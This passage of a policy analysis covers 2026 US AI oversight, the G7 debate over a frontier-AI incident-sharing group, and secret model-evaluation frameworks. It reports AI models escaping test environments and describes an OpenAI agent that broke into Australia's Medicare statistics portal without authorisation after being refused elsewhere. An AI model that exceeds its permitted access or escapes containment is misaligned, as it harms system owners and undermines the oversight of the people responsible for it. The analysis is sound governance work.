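An AI version might work similarly when a developer hides an incident, with an inspector asking for the test records and a panel deciding on a penalty. But FINRA's penalties work because a firm it expels usually can't keep dealing with the public. An AI company that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models. Only Congress could make membership a condition of doing business, so the plan would need legislation to have much force, even though it looks like an alternative to legislation.

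It would also need a supervisor. No federal agency has authority over AI like the SEC's authority over its industry. CAISI has the expertise but no power to approve rules or hear appeals, and the FTC has enforcement lawyers but few people who can test a frontier model. Clayton's intelligence office would be a strange choice, because companies would report their weaknesses to people whose main job is to collect secrets. Congress could give the task to CAISI, but CAISI would then have to regulate companies while promoting American AI abroad.

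Antitrust law is another reason to involve Congress. Courts have given some antitrust protection to rules that Wall Street firms adopt under SEC supervision, because Congress gave the SEC that role. Six AI companies that agreed among themselves to delay dangerous models would not have that protection.

If such a body failed, the most likely reason would be that its biggest members controlled it. FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms and could do without any one of them. An AI regulator with six members would depend on each for money and expertise, and its inspectors might hope to work for the companies they inspect. The members could also write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, which would keep out smaller rivals without making anyone safer.

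Bernard Madoff's fraud is a warning that a supervisor is only useful if it does its own checking. Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had been a leading figure in FINRA's predecessor, and the industry's examiners visited his brokerage firm for years without uncovering the fraud. The SEC also missed it despite repeated tips, so self-regulation wasn't solely to blame.

Speed could be a problem even if Congress did everything right. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't wield that much government power unsupervised. An AI regulator set up like FINRA might have to wait for a federal agency before it could shut out a developer with a dangerous system.

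Nuclear power is a more encouraging example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them confidentially. It has far fewer members than FINRA and can't revoke a licence, yet operators take it seriously because one bad accident could turn the public against every plant, and a poor grade can raise their insurance premiums. AI companies have a similar shared interest, since a disaster at one would probably bring strict laws for all. But nuclear operators also have a federal regulator that can close a plant, and AI companies don't.

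If the industry does build something like this, it may start from the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the Force and the six companies will now communicate through the Forum. This is convenient for Clayton's staff, who will have one contact instead of six. But the Forum would be a poor channel for urgent incident reports, which should go straight from the developer to the government, and for information a company wants to keep from its rivals.

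### From October to December

Little is public about what the Force did in the seven weeks after its first meeting, though it may have worked in private. In early November, the White House official who explained the US refusal of the French proposal cited the Force as the American approach. By then, its known output was a warning, a charter, and a decision to commission a report.

Its next known step was the meeting with the six companies on 3 December. Clayton's three vice chairs took part, as did Kratsios, who isn't on the reported lists of members. The White House published the resulting commitments that evening on one of its X accounts, according to Stan.

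The meeting set deadlines for the Accord, which had none before. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that this "adds heft to the agreement". Faisal is less impressed and points out that the companies have no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice. Nor has anyone defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor. Companies are under more pressure than they were in October, because one that hasn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day can expect to be asked why. But a company could meet every deadline without making its models safer.

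On the same day, after rumours that an AI breakthrough could defeat older forms of encryption, the Force and the companies issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They said that recent advances pose no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography, according to The News International.

The government's quick response was useful, and it could consult some of the world's best codebreakers at the NSA. But "immediate" and "widespread" don't rule out a slower or narrower threat, which banks also need to know about. The companies with the most to lose from a panic also helped to issue the reassurance. An explanation of who had checked the claim, and how, would have made it easier to trust.

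As of 6 December, the Force does not appear to have published Michael's reporting procedure, the science council's study or any recommendations to the President. The companies' board committees aim to meet by 31 January, which would leave the Force 12 days to consider their findings before its 12 February deadline. The first outside audits will probably still be under way then, so Clayton may have to advise Trump on whether self-policing works before any auditor has reported. Trump could extend the Force's term to wait for the results.

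## The French proposal to the G7 and the American refusal

On 20 October 2026, five days after the Force adopted its charter, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, met online with her G7 counterparts and tried again, without success, to get the United States into a joint group on frontier AI. American officials had accepted the text that opened the talks in the spring, but France asked for more as the year went on.

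### The May declaration

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. The United States took part and the meeting adopted a joint declaration, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

In the G7 (2026) declaration, ministers promised to start discussions during France's presidency on the "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". A risk assessment framework is the procedure a company or government uses to decide how dangerous a model is. If British testers count how many steps of a cyberattack a model can finish, while Japanese testers count how many software flaws it finds, nobody can tell whether the two countries agree about how dangerous it is. Making the results comparable is useful and doesn't require anyone to share secrets.

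The ministers also wanted these discussions to promote innovation and drive the adoption of AI. They wanted to include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing offices that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They did not mention incidents or a new group. They used the word "safety" only when writing about children online, and called for AI that is "secure, responsible and trustworthy".

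The G7 had already dropped the word "safety" a year earlier. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that it did not appear in the leaders' 2025 statement on AI and saw the omission as part of a broader shift in international AI policy. The distinction between safety and security is clearer in English than in French, where "sécurité" often covers both protecting a model from attackers and preventing it from harming people.

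Le Hénanff conceded that it would be "highly ambitious" to hope for firm and detailed American commitments on data centres' energy use (CP24, 2026). She counted it as a success that the Americans now recognised the need to discuss the issue, which they hadn't at the start of the talks.

### The lunch at Evian

When G7 leaders met at Evian on 15 June, the US export-control directive had just cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reports that this worried allies, whose companies and agencies rely on American models that Washington can apparently switch off. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called the directive a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American radio station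 WOKV.

The leaders had lunch with AI executives on 17 June. Macron wanted democracies to regulate AI jointly. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an "international forum" where countries could draw up guardrails, and said that AI safety shouldn't be left to technology companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada was in favour, but the lunch produced nothing binding.

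These ideas sound alike but differ over who would be in charge. A US-led alliance was more likely to appeal to Trump than a forum of equals. But it would have been a strange result for the Europeans, who had come to Evian seeking checks on American dominance, according to Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, noticed the same difficulty in the companies' message, which called for global rules while US strategic interests increasingly shaped those rules.

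Access was the more urgent subject. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led talks on how to deploy the most advanced models through "trusted partners", and that he had discussed options with Amodei. Trump's June order had used the same phrase for organisations that receive a model before the public does, but at Evian it meant allies. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that broader access could let G7 countries use American models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. The leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed the scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, but they didn't settle it there.

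Anthropic had a commercial reason to want such a scheme because it had just lost its foreign customers for two models. Uljan Sharka, who leads the Italian AI company Domyn, did not blame Trump for that loss. He said American officials "were pushed and forced to take action" by how Anthropic had advertised its models' skill at finding software flaws (The National, 2026).

Access to a model doesn't replace testing it. A French bank that can use Mythos 5 may find security flaws in its own software, but it won't learn whether the model tends to break out of a test environment. "We test planes before flying them," the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in support of testing at the time of the summit.

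Access became less urgent when the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions two weeks after the Evian summit. By September, after AI models had escaped from test environments over the summer, France was asking for something more specific than any proposal made at the summit lunch, and its request covered incidents.

### What Le Hénanff asked for

Le Hénanff later told the French Senate that she had held ministerial meetings in September and October to get the G7 countries to commit to a high-level working group. Κουνέλη, citing Politico, reports that the group would assess the safety of the most advanced models and that its members would exchange information about risks and incidents.

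Suppose an American developer discovers that its model entered a Lyon hospital's computers during a test, and tells US officials. Those officials could alert the French government through the group, and the French could check whether other hospitals had the same weakness. Without the group, France would depend on the developer or an American official thinking to contact it. Such a case is plausible, since one of OpenAI's incidents involved an Australian health system.

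It is less clear how the group would have assessed models. "High-level" usually means senior officials who can speak for their governments, and they don't run tests. They might have commissioned tests from national institutes, or just compared results that the institutes already had. Comparing results would have gone modestly beyond the May declaration, but commissioning tests would have gone much further, because somebody would have had to persuade American companies to hand over their models.

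Canada wanted to go further. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). They probably spoke at or around Le Hénanff's September meeting. Prime Minister Mark Carney had said the week before that a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense.

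Carney chaired that board for seven years. The G20, a larger group of major economies, set it up in 2009 after the financial crisis. It looks for dangers in the world's financial system and recommends rules, but its members decide whether to adopt them. Unlike the G7, it has a permanent staff.

The timing was unlucky. Solomon described his board on the day Trump gave a UN speech against a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Le Hénanff's group was much smaller than Solomon's board, but American officials heard about both within weeks of the speech.

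### The conclusions of 20 October

The October meeting covered AI security and the protection of children online. All seven countries took part, along with the EU and the OECD. Afterwards France published conclusions on AI security in its own name. The fullest account is *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese report that draws on the Japanese government's translation.

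The conclusions cover more than the May declaration did, including unintended behaviour that could lead to people losing control of a model. They also describe a discussion of what developers could do at every stage of their work, including before release, and a need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information on risks and incidents.

The conclusions are much more tentative about the group. A dedicated high-level group was one of several ways ministers could consider to strengthen coordination through existing G7 channels. Its purpose in the conclusions also differs from the one Le Hénanff gave the Senate. The group would help the G7's separate policy tracks coordinate, especially during a serious, fast-moving incident involving a frontier model.

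There are four such channels. Digital ministries and national cybersecurity agencies each have a working group, finance ministries and central banks have a group of cyber experts, and foreign ministries have the fourth group. If a new model could break into banking software, all four might discuss it separately, and the finance group might not hear what the cybersecurity agencies had found. A group above them could fix that without assessing any models.

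The conclusions leave the assessment of models mostly to existing organisations, such as the network of testing offices, the OECD and the standards bodies, working voluntarily with developers. France may have softened its request in the hope that the US would agree. Or Le Hénanff may have thought the group would do both jobs and emphasised the more impressive one to the senators.

| | Joint declaration, 29 May | French conclusions, 20 October |
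|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it | All G7 members, including the United States | The French presidency |
| Assessing models | Talks on making risk assessments comparable | Use the work of existing bodies, with developers' voluntary help |
| Sharing information on incidents | Not mentioned | Members need a coordinated approach |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Listed among the risks |
| A high-level group | Not mentioned | One option among several |

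### Why it matters who signs

Neither text is legally binding, but a government can be held to wording it has approved, so its officials review a joint statement beforehand and object to anything they don't want quoted against them. If the United States had approved the sentence on incidents, a French official could have cited it the next time an American model escaped. Because it did not, an American official can reply that the sentence is France's view of the meeting.

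In the conclusions, only the French presidency recognizes that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are inherently global. This may be a drafting habit, or it may mean that someone in the meeting would not agree to even that statement.

An advantage of a text issued by the presidency alone is that other members can't weaken it. The agreed texts of 2025 and May 2026 avoided the word "safety" and left out incidents, but France could include whatever it thought the discussion had covered. Canada had used a similar method during its presidency. *Taking Stock of Canada’s 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain* (2025), from the Italian think tank IAI, records that leaders at the 2025 summit approved short statements on particular subjects, and that Canada put the wider discussion in a chair's summary. Such a summary tells outsiders more about the discussion, but it's a poor foundation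 for a new group because a group needs its members to take part.

### Le Hénanff's account to the Senate

On 4 November the French Senate questioned Le Hénanff about the government's AI strategy, including digital security, competitiveness and jobs (Molierac, 2026, *Souveraineté et emplois*). She told the senators that the G7 initiative had not succeeded because the United States had chosen its own approach. She said Washington was not willing at this stage to issue a joint statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. She regretted this but said France would carry on with the other Europeans.

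Le Hénanff's mention of "the other six" implied that every G7 member except the United States was ready to sign. That is plausible, but she had an obvious reason to describe a failed negotiation as six against one, and in her reported remarks she didn't say what each country had accepted.

In the remarks that Κουνέλη relays, she also didn't explain which assessment the Americans meant. The most likely candidates are the Force's recommendations to Trump and the risk study that the Force had commissioned from his science council. If it was either, the request to wait was reasonable in one way, because the Force was barely two weeks old when the ministers met on 20 October, and a government that hasn't settled its own policy has good reason not to commit to an international one.

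The Force's 120 days run until 12 February 2027, but France's G7 presidency ends on 31 December 2026, and the United States holds the next one. If France waited for the Force to finish, it would have to ask for the group at meetings chaired by American officials.

### The White House's reply

The White House official who spoke to Politico explained the refusal differently, saying the proposed body had no clearly defined duties and would create needless bureaucracy. According to Κουνέλη, the official then described the Force as bringing government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models. France had wanted governments to work with each other.

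The complaint about the group's duties is partly fair. The October conclusions don't specify who would sit on the group, how often it would meet or whether it would ever examine a model, and they give it a different main job from the one in Le Hénanff's testimony. But a group that is only one of several options will naturally be vague, and American officials could have suggested duties for it at the meeting, which they attended.

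The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker. The group would have consisted of existing officials, so it would mainly have taken up their time. Four channels for discussing AI and cybersecurity already existed, and a fifth could have added to the clutter, though France argued that the four needed connecting. The United States doesn't object to small G7 groups in general. In the May declaration, its representatives had welcomed the continued work of groups on semiconductors, digital standards and quantum technology.

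American officials may also have wondered what France hoped to gain. Two weeks before Evian, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, asked Le Hénanff how France would turn its leadership of the digital talks into a lasting competitive advantage for its companies, according to the chamber's record. Macron then went to Evian to push for European access to American models. France also has a frontier developer, Mistral AI. A group that assessed the most advanced models would have spent most of its time on American ones, and the governments of countries with competing developers would have taken part. The official didn't make this argument, which is stronger than the objection about bureaucracy.

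The United States might join later if, as one account has it, it was waiting for its own assessment, but an assessment was unlikely to change its mind if it thought the group was unnecessary, as the other account has it. The administration could hold both views, or different officials could have told France and Politico different things. France would be unwise to assume that the more hopeful account is correct.

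### The other five countries

Canada was the most enthusiastic. It supported the US-led coalition at Evian. In September it proposed a stronger body than France's, and in November it joined France in a separate declaration.

Japan was favourable to the proposal. Its minister at the October meeting, Hisayuki Fujii, said it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier models, and offered to cooperate with the other members and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information. But he put more weight on the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 when it held the G7 presidency, and under which developers voluntarily publish reports on how they follow a code of conduct. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round in 2025, and 31 in the second.

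春夏冬 argues that building on existing work suits Japan because it already runs a framework it can contribute, whereas a new international organisation would start a contest over who designs and leads it. This probably made Japan a less forceful advocate for the new group than Canada. But the Hiroshima reports would be a poor substitute for exchanging information on incidents, because developers write them voluntarily about their own practices.

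The positions of Britain, Germany and Italy are harder to establish. All three attended in October, and Le Hénanff counted them on France's side when speaking of the other six. Britain had some reason to be cautious. Its AI Security Institute already tests American models before release, and a public argument with Washington could put that access at risk. Britain had also refused, with the United States, to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It said then that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, which is close to what the White House official said about the French group.

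### After the refusal

On 9 November, five days after the Senate hearing, France secured a declaration on AI safety outside the G7. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first governments to sign. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as did four people from civil society organisations, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

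The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive material, and to create a shared public collection that could include test methods and results. They also called progress on incident reporting urgent. These commitments are more detailed than anything in the October conclusions, and publishing the findings would help countries that were never going to be in a G7 group.

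Only two of the seven G7 governments were on that first list, but it included companies from all seven countries. Britain's Synthesia, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn and Japan's Sakana AI signed without their governments, as did the four American companies. Governments usually endorse safety texts more readily than companies do. Companies may have seen little risk in signing this one because it has no penalties, and signing lets them show customers in Europe that they cooperate. The declaration remains open to the other five governments.

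The US government's absence is the biggest gap. Anthropic and OpenAI can share what they find in their own models, but they can't share what CAISI or the NSA has learned from testing them. Google, Meta and xAI, which had all signed Trump's Accord, were not on the first list either.

The G7 has kept working on narrower AI subjects. On 16 October, a day after finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to the financial system, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imagined crisis, such as an AI-assisted attack on several banks at once, to work out who would contact whom. The G7 has not announced a date. The exercises could help members prepare for some of what France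 wanted the group to handle, but they would cover only banks and emergencies that someone has thought of in advance.

Le Hénanff proposed resuming the safety talks in December, but as of 6 December there was no public sign that they had resumed. France hosted a G7 summit on AI that month, as Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026) announced on 4 December, but it was for competition enforcement officials. Its subject was the inputs that AI companies need, which the May declaration had listed as computing power, data, energy and talent. All G7 members had welcomed that summit in May, so it is not evidence that the US had changed its position on the safety talks.

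France has until the end of the year to call another meeting. The United States takes over the presidency on 1 January and will then have most of the control over what the G7 discusses. The other members could still raise the group, but they would need the government that turned it down to put it on the agenda. If the Force recommended in February that the United States work with allies, American officials would be well placed to revive the idea and give the group the clear duties they said it lacked.

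## Whether the Force does what the G7 group would have done

The White House offered the Force as the American alternative to the French group, but their work would have overlapped little. The table compares both with the testing US agencies were already doing. "Documented" means a published text, an official record or a company's own account supports the entry. "Announced" means officials have promised something no outsider has yet seen working. France's group never met, so its column lists only what France proposed.

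| Question | Existing US testing | The Force | The French group, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models? | CAISI and partner agencies, plus the NSA for cyber abilities (documented) | It has named no testers (unknown) | Mostly existing institutes; its own role is unclear |
| Which models? | Those that developers submit (documented); the threshold for "covered" models is secret (unknown) | Unknown | The most advanced ones, with no threshold |
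| Before or after release? | Both (documented) | Unknown | Not specified |
| Who sees the results? | The developer and some federal agencies (documented) | Unknown | Member governments |
| Who hears about incidents? | No published procedure (unknown) | US officials, through a system that Emil Michael is designing (announced) | Member governments |
| Who can stop a release? | The Commerce Department cut off foreign users once (documented), on disputed legal grounds | Nobody, without another agency's powers (documented) | Nobody |
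| What binds companies? | Voluntary agreements (documented) | The Accord, a voluntary pledge (documented) | Nothing |

The Force and the French group overlap most in collecting incident reports. The Force would collect them for the US government, while the French group would have shared them between governments. Neither has its own testers, and neither could block a model.

### Who tests American models

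CAISI's agreements with developers and the NSA's classified cyber tests both predate the Force, and none of the Force's committees appears to test models. If the White House official meant that the Force assesses frontier models, no public evidence supports that claim.

The Force has some connection to this work through Sean Cairncross, who helps run its working group on the Accord. He is also the national cyber director, and his White House office is deeply involved in the June order's scheme for early access to models. He could tell the other members what the tests found, though nobody has announced that he does.

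CAISI used to be the easiest part of the system for outsiders to follow, because it published some of its findings. Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the June order. The *Journal* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. It is unclear whether the pause has ended. While it lasts, an allied government without its own access to a model can't read the findings CAISI would once have published.

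At the start of August, officials finished the voluntary framework that the June order had asked for. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft also attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The officials said they would not publish the framework. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that the officials also told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

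Smaller developers complained that they couldn't easily decide whether to join a framework they hadn't seen. Some may stay out of government review simply because they don't know what it involves. It is also unclear whether the framework covers models that anyone can download. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that open-source models came up in the meetings but gave no details. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as applying to certain models whose developers keep their code private.

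### A licensing system in practice

Under a licensing system, a company needs an official's permission to sell its product. The June order says it creates no such requirement. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the administration's system "de facto" licensing, meaning that it works like licensing despite what the order says.

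On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). It accepted the arrangement for this launch but objected to making it the usual practice. The same day, the government let some US organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. For a short time, therefore, officials were deciding who could use the newest models from two of the leading American developers.

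Critics from across American politics read these events similarly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had really set up involuntary preapproval, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed set on something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

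The administration appears to have little legal basis for a mandatory approval system. Just Security pointed out soon after Trump signed the June order that requiring approval would legally need either an existing statute, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one. Courts would quickly block an attempt to require it without one.

Export law may not fill the gap. Under its "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. But a chatbot's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department has taken the position that potential access to something that doesn't exist is not a release, according to the Harvard Law Review. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for them was due to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's officials rescinded in May 2025.

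These weaknesses haven't mattered much, because no developer has taken the question to court. Anthropic objected in June and still complied within hours. A company planning a launch has good reason to accept a request from a government that can disrupt it.

"Licensing" therefore fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June. It is harder to judge whether the word fits the framework in place since August, because outsiders don't know whether any developer has refused to take part or, if one has, what happened to it. The system also lacks some useful features of ordinary licensing, in which applicants can usually read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal.

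### What the government has refused to release

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often litigates against the administration, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued for it on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government is applying the framework in secret "pursuant to unknown legal authorities".

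The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) qualified his headline, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, with "Very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining the clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the "trusted partners" who get models early, and the legal authority for all of this.

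On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The refusal came despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It became public in early November, around the time the White House official was recommending the Force to Politico as the American approach.

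The government did have to describe the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identify the partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before release. These records date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

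Those emails are better evidence for the licensing argument than anything the critics had in August. The government drew the names from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted to the national cyber director's office. A developer may still choose its public release date, but the government tells it which customers may have the model before then.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Few companies would submit their customer lists if a rival could request them a month later, and publishing the questions in a cyber test would let developers train their models to pass it. But the only record the government cites on the legal basis is a draft executive order from May, which it withheld to protect internal deliberations and legal advice, without claiming that releasing it would harm national security. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and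 right have asked the White House to publish the framework. They want the rules of the process, which the government could probably release without the test questions or customer lists.

Allies have an extra reason to want the text, because it could show whether developers can share models with them. Axios couldn't establish whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't respond. Two months later, Conner still called it an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, American testing may have made joint testing with allies harder, whatever the G7 decides.

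### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

One of the summer's incidents shows how much difference either arrangement might have made. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

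The harm appears to have been small. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive" but said nobody had asked the agent to break in. He said it was the first known case of an AI agent getting into the Australian government's systems without permission. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three more government systems were potentially affected.

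It is not certain that this was a safety test. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, which suggests a test or a training exercise. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese assumed that the research into medicine spending was done for commercial reasons.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for the public to report security flaws. The email explained that a model had used the flaw to read files, but staff didn't see it for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after speaking to Sam Altman, and said that OpenAI had taken "way too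 long".

About 92 days therefore passed before the Prime Minister's office heard of the breach. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to document it, the company then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia, and the Australian government took another nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office.

The Force did not exist then. If the rule it announced on 9 October had applied, OpenAI should have told the US authorities without delay and worked with Services Australia, since the rule also covers organisations whose systems a model reaches. Stan reported that the Force's leaders warned specifically against "delayed notification". Following the rule would have avoided most of the 29 days between OpenAI noticing the incident and reporting it, but not the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed it.

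The Force's known rules don't require American officials to pass a report to the country concerned. Australia might well have heard anyway, because it is a close intelligence partner of the United States. A call from Clayton's office to Canberra would have reached senior people faster than an email to a tip-off address.

The French group would have had a different problem, because Australia isn't in the G7 and wasn't a guest at the digital ministers' meeting in May. OpenAI would have told American officials, who would have told the group, and a member such as Britain or Canada would then have had to warn Australia. That could have happened within a day or two, but only if the group allowed members to pass on what they heard. The October conclusions don't address whether it would have.

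The group might also have ignored the case. High-level officials tend to reserve their time for emergencies, and the leak of some spending statistics isn't one. The breach was important because the agent kept going after the websites had refused it, and another agent might do the same at a hospital. A good reporting rule would cover what a model did as well as how much harm it caused. Neither Michael's unpublished procedure nor the French proposal is specific enough to show whether it would cover both.

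More testing before release would probably not have helped, because the model was already running inside OpenAI without its normal safeguards. The June order's early access scheme starts at most 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, but a developer may use a model internally long before that, and some internal models never go on sale.

It is unclear whether OpenAI told American officials before it told Australia. If it did, they had time to warn Australia but apparently didn't. Otherwise, the US government may have known no more than Australia did about an American company's model breaking into a foreign government's computers.

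### Washington's best arguments

The administration has better arguments than the ones in the White House official's brief explanation to Politico. Most of the leading Western developers are American, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. Federal agencies can therefore reach them through agreements, contracts and export controls, which a G7 committee could not use.

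This is a good reason for the United States to run its own tests, but a weaker reason to stay out of the group, because a group without the United States would have lacked its access to the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has also shown that a foreign government can examine American models with the developers' consent.

Washington has a better argument on secrecy. A detailed report on how a model breaks into software is close to instructions for doing it, and seven governments plus the EU would be more likely to leak it than one. Washington also has a technical asset to protect. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the June order provides for a benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a workable mandatory system would need. The French proposal included nothing as concrete.

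But governments can share a conclusion without sharing the method. American officials could tell France that a model can attack a bank's network unaided, and keep the test questions secret. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. Those tests show that two governments can test a model together without delaying its launch for long. They didn't involve the NSA's classified benchmark, though, so they don't prove that the benchmark's results would be easy to share.

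The administration could also argue that a vague group would slow everyone down. The French group had no power to approve models, so it couldn't have delayed a release directly. It might have delayed a decision if American officials had felt obliged to consult it first, a real risk in a fast-moving emergency. The Force has also been vague. Two months after it demanded incident reports, it had not published a procedure for submitting them.

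One government can act faster than seven, as Commerce did against Anthropic in June. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. CAISI's later verdict on Fable 5's safeguards suggests that the government may have chosen the wrong target. Joining the French group wouldn't have slowed the US down, since an agreement to exchange information doesn't stop a member from acting alone.

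RANE also warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. This is a stronger objection to the administration's own practice than to France's plan, because a foreign bank that lost Fable 5 overnight in June has some reason to consider a supplier whose models Washington can't block.

### France's best arguments

France can argue its citizens bear the risks of models their government can't inspect. Australia's experience supports this. Its security agencies hadn't detected the breach before OpenAI reported it by email, and Albanese ordered an inquiry partly to find out why. Even then, officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email.

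However, the French group wouldn't necessarily have let anyone inspect a model. The October conclusions left assessment to existing institutes and developers' goodwill. A French official might have received a summary of an American test, which would have been of some use but much less informative than examining the model.

A second argument is that companies shouldn't judge themselves. OpenAI's handling of the breach is good evidence for this. The company decided when to tell Australia and whom to tell, and it treated its own agent's break-in much as an outside researcher would treat a flaw found by chance. In remarks published by the Institute for Law & AI, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports from companies "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents.

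OpenAI did look for the breach, though, and disclosed it when it might have kept quiet. The argument is also for independent checks, which one government can provide as well as seven. CAISI is independent of the developers and can examine a model more closely than a group of senior officials could. France would need to show that national checks miss something.

They do leave a gap when an incident crosses a border, and France's case is strongest here. A model running on an American company's computers can reach a server in Canberra or Lyon in less than a second. The summer's incidents also involved Hugging Face, which three French entrepreneurs founded in New York. The US government has less reason to hurry when the victim is foreign, and a victim that doesn't know about a breach can't ask for help. An agreed list of contacts, with a rule to notify the affected country first, would solve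 much of this problem and cost almost nothing.

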